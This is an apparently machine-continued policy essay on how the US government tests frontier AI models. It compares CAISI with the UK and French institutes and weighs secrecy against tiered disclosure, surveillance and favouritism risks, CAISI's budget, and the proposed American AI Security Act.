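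The UK's AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government department, and ministers can change its remit by announcement. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said that it would not work on bias or free speech. Its better record therefore owes more to money and consistent support from ministers than to formal independence, and a future minister could end that record as quickly as Cairncross stopped CAISI's reports.

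In 2025 France formed a network called INESIA from offices it already had: its cybersecurity agency, its national computer science institute, its national measurement laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry. Using existing offices avoided the delay of founding a new agency and brought security officials and civilian scientists together from the start. But the members have other duties, and no single team works only on frontier AI. A network like this suits a country with strong laboratories and few frontier developers better than it would suit the United States.

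### What secrecy protects

Some test questions have to stay secret because a published test soon stops measuring ability reliably. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 problems. If 30 of the problems leak into its training data and it learns those answers, it will get all 30 right and about 28 of the other 70. Its score will rise from 40 to about 58 even though its ability hasn't changed.

Findings can also help attackers. A report that a model found a way into a common type of hospital software can help hospitals, but it helps a criminal more if the criminal reads it before hospitals have installed a fix.

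Confidentiality can also persuade companies to share more. Developers give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, and they would be unlikely to do so if rivals could read everything the testers wrote. Confidentiality matters most where the law gives officials no right to the information, because a company that dislikes how officials handle its secrets can stop cooperating.

These are good reasons to withhold test questions, attack methods, details of unfixed weaknesses and trade secrets. They don't justify hiding how many models the government has tested, which dangers it tested for, or how it decides to delay a release.

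### What secrecy costs

Testers make mistakes that outsiders could catch. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would count the task as a success, even if the agent had made a serious mistake along the way. Anyone who reads a description of the test can see the problem. If the government classifies its test for hacking ability, only people with a security clearance, which most specialists don't have, can look for a similar flaw.

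Defenders need explanations as well as instructions. By November, a string of outages had hit banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. According to Hindustan Times, patches for weaknesses that AI had found caused the outages, and Democrats complained that the administration was slow to explain what was happening. An engineer who knows why a patch is urgent can decide whether to install it immediately or test it first, instead of having to guess.

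The NSA has a particular problem with trust. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted for use in encryption. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it, and NIST withdrew its approval the following year. If the NSA now certifies a model as safe or a rival's as dangerous, foreign governments and some American companies will remember this.

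States can't easily fill the gap. In November, New York launched a testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and the use of a $500 million computing partnership. But according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It could check an official claim about a released model, but would have no access to models that companies keep in-house.

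### Release in tiers

Officials don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can give different readers different parts of a result.

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared officials and the developer | Test questions, attack methods and full results | At once |
| Operators who have to act, such as hospitals and banks | What to fix, how urgently, and how to do it safely | Within days |
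| Congressional committees and an independent inspector | Full results, and every decision to delay or block a model | Quarterly, and at once for a blocked model |
| The public | Models and dangers tested, scores with ranges, and the number of releases delayed | When a model comes out, and otherwise on fixed dates |

Other fields already publish some findings and withhold or delay others. The US Federal Reserve publishes how each large bank fares in its annual stress test but keeps its supervisory ratings of banks confidential. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

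A 90-day limit would be too short for a weakness in encryption, which takes years to replace. An agency could ask for more time, but a named official should have to give the reason in writing, and someone outside the agency should have to agree to the extension. Without such a rule, nearly everything will stay secret, because an official could lose a career for releasing a harmful result but faces no penalty for withholding a harmless one.

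The tier for operators is the hardest to protect. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 87% with 200. Officials should therefore assume that attackers will read any advice written for hospitals, and should tell hospitals what to install without explaining how the attack works.

### How officials could abuse the information

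An analyst studying how criminals use AI would like to read what people type into it, but those conversations also contain medical questions, business plans and political opinions. Memorandum 11 forbids the national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It does not forbid lawful surveillance, and it gives nobody a right to sue if officials violate the ban. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

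The word "unlawful" may rule out little when the interpretation of the law is secret. For years, for example, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a reading of the law that the public could not see. After a leak exposed the programme in 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

Most monitoring of AI development can be done without reading private conversations. Testers need access to the model, and analysts need figures on compute, research and incidents. To monitor misuse, a company can search its own records and report how many accounts it closed for attempted hacking, without handing over what anyone wrote. A law could exclude customers' data from testing agreements and still let investigators get a warrant for a particular suspect, as they do now.

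Favouritism is harder to prevent, because the government buys from the same companies it tests. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* notes that Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, was not among them. There is no public evidence that the dispute led to the June order against Anthropic's models, but as long as the order is unpublished, the government can't show that the two were unrelated.

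Memorandum 11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, and lets agency heads grant waivers for up to a year. An official who can cancel a contract, grant a waiver and hold up a product has considerable influence over a company, even without using these powers.

Moving the work back to the Commerce Department would not remove the danger. Commerce promotes American industry and licenses its exports. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia shares associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a chip buyer suspected of smuggling, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The department says it followed proper procedure. The better protection is to give every company the same tests and thresholds, publish the thresholds, and record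 in writing the reasons for treating any model differently.

Monitoring could also concentrate power in the government. If only the president's circle knows what unreleased models can do, it could give friendly agencies or firms early use of them, or exaggerate a danger to justify emergency powers. Courts and voters couldn't object because they wouldn't know. Reporting every blocked or delayed model to committee members of both parties would make such abuse riskier. It would do little harm to security, because these committees already handle similar secrets.

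### Money

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 184 staff and $84 million a year. That budget would be more than eight times the present one, roughly what Britain spends on UK AISI, and less than the cost of building one leading model. It comes to about $457,000 per employee, which would have to cover computing and contractors as well as salaries.

This does not seem extravagant next to OpenAI's own spending. Its median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. CAISI's whole budget would buy that much AI for about 17 people, with nothing left for their salaries. For 184 people it would cost $110 million, more than the institute's entire proposal. CAISI would need less than this, since developers usually let testers use their models for free and not all of its staff would run experiments. But free access comes from the companies being tested,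 so an office that depends on it can't easily risk a dispute with them.

The $84 million is a small sum for a federal programme, and testing models for hacking skill is worthwhile however fast AI progresses. It is less certain that CAISI could spend the money well, because it would be competing for staff with companies that pay far more, and its leaders keep leaving. A larger budget would also do the public little good if the White House can still tell CAISI not to publish its results.

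### A mandate in law

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

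The deadline protects companies from delays at an understaffed office, but it could also let a dangerous model through if several developers submitted models in the same month. The bill would replace the informal pressure of 2026 with a legal duty, which is a real improvement. But it would have the NSA both judge the models and recommend the conditions for releasing them, and the review would not cover the automation of AI research. Because deployment triggers the review, a model kept inside the company might never be reviewed.

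Dividing the work would be safer. The NSA could test for hacking ability and the intelligence agencies could follow foreign projects, since nobody else has the staff or the sources. CAISI could run the other tests, combine all the results and publish what is safe to publish. Some of its employees would need security clearances. A separate official, answerable to Congress, would decide whether to delay a model and would explain each decision in writing. The White House could settle disputes between agencies without editing their findings. Coordination would be slower than under one person, so the law would also need an emergency power that expires quickly unless renewed.

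CAISI would need protection as well as duties. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, even though the post has a four-year term. But the bureau announces its publication dates far in advance, and the next month's report came out on time and was also weak. A law that fixed dates for CAISI's reports might therefore protect them better than one that only made its director harder to dismiss, because people would notice the same day if a report failed to appear.

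Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues describe plans for hearings on how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that would investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small to override a veto, so a new mandate for CAISI would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Committees can act sooner on their own, by calling CAISI's former directors to testify and asking in closed session for a list of every model the government has held back.
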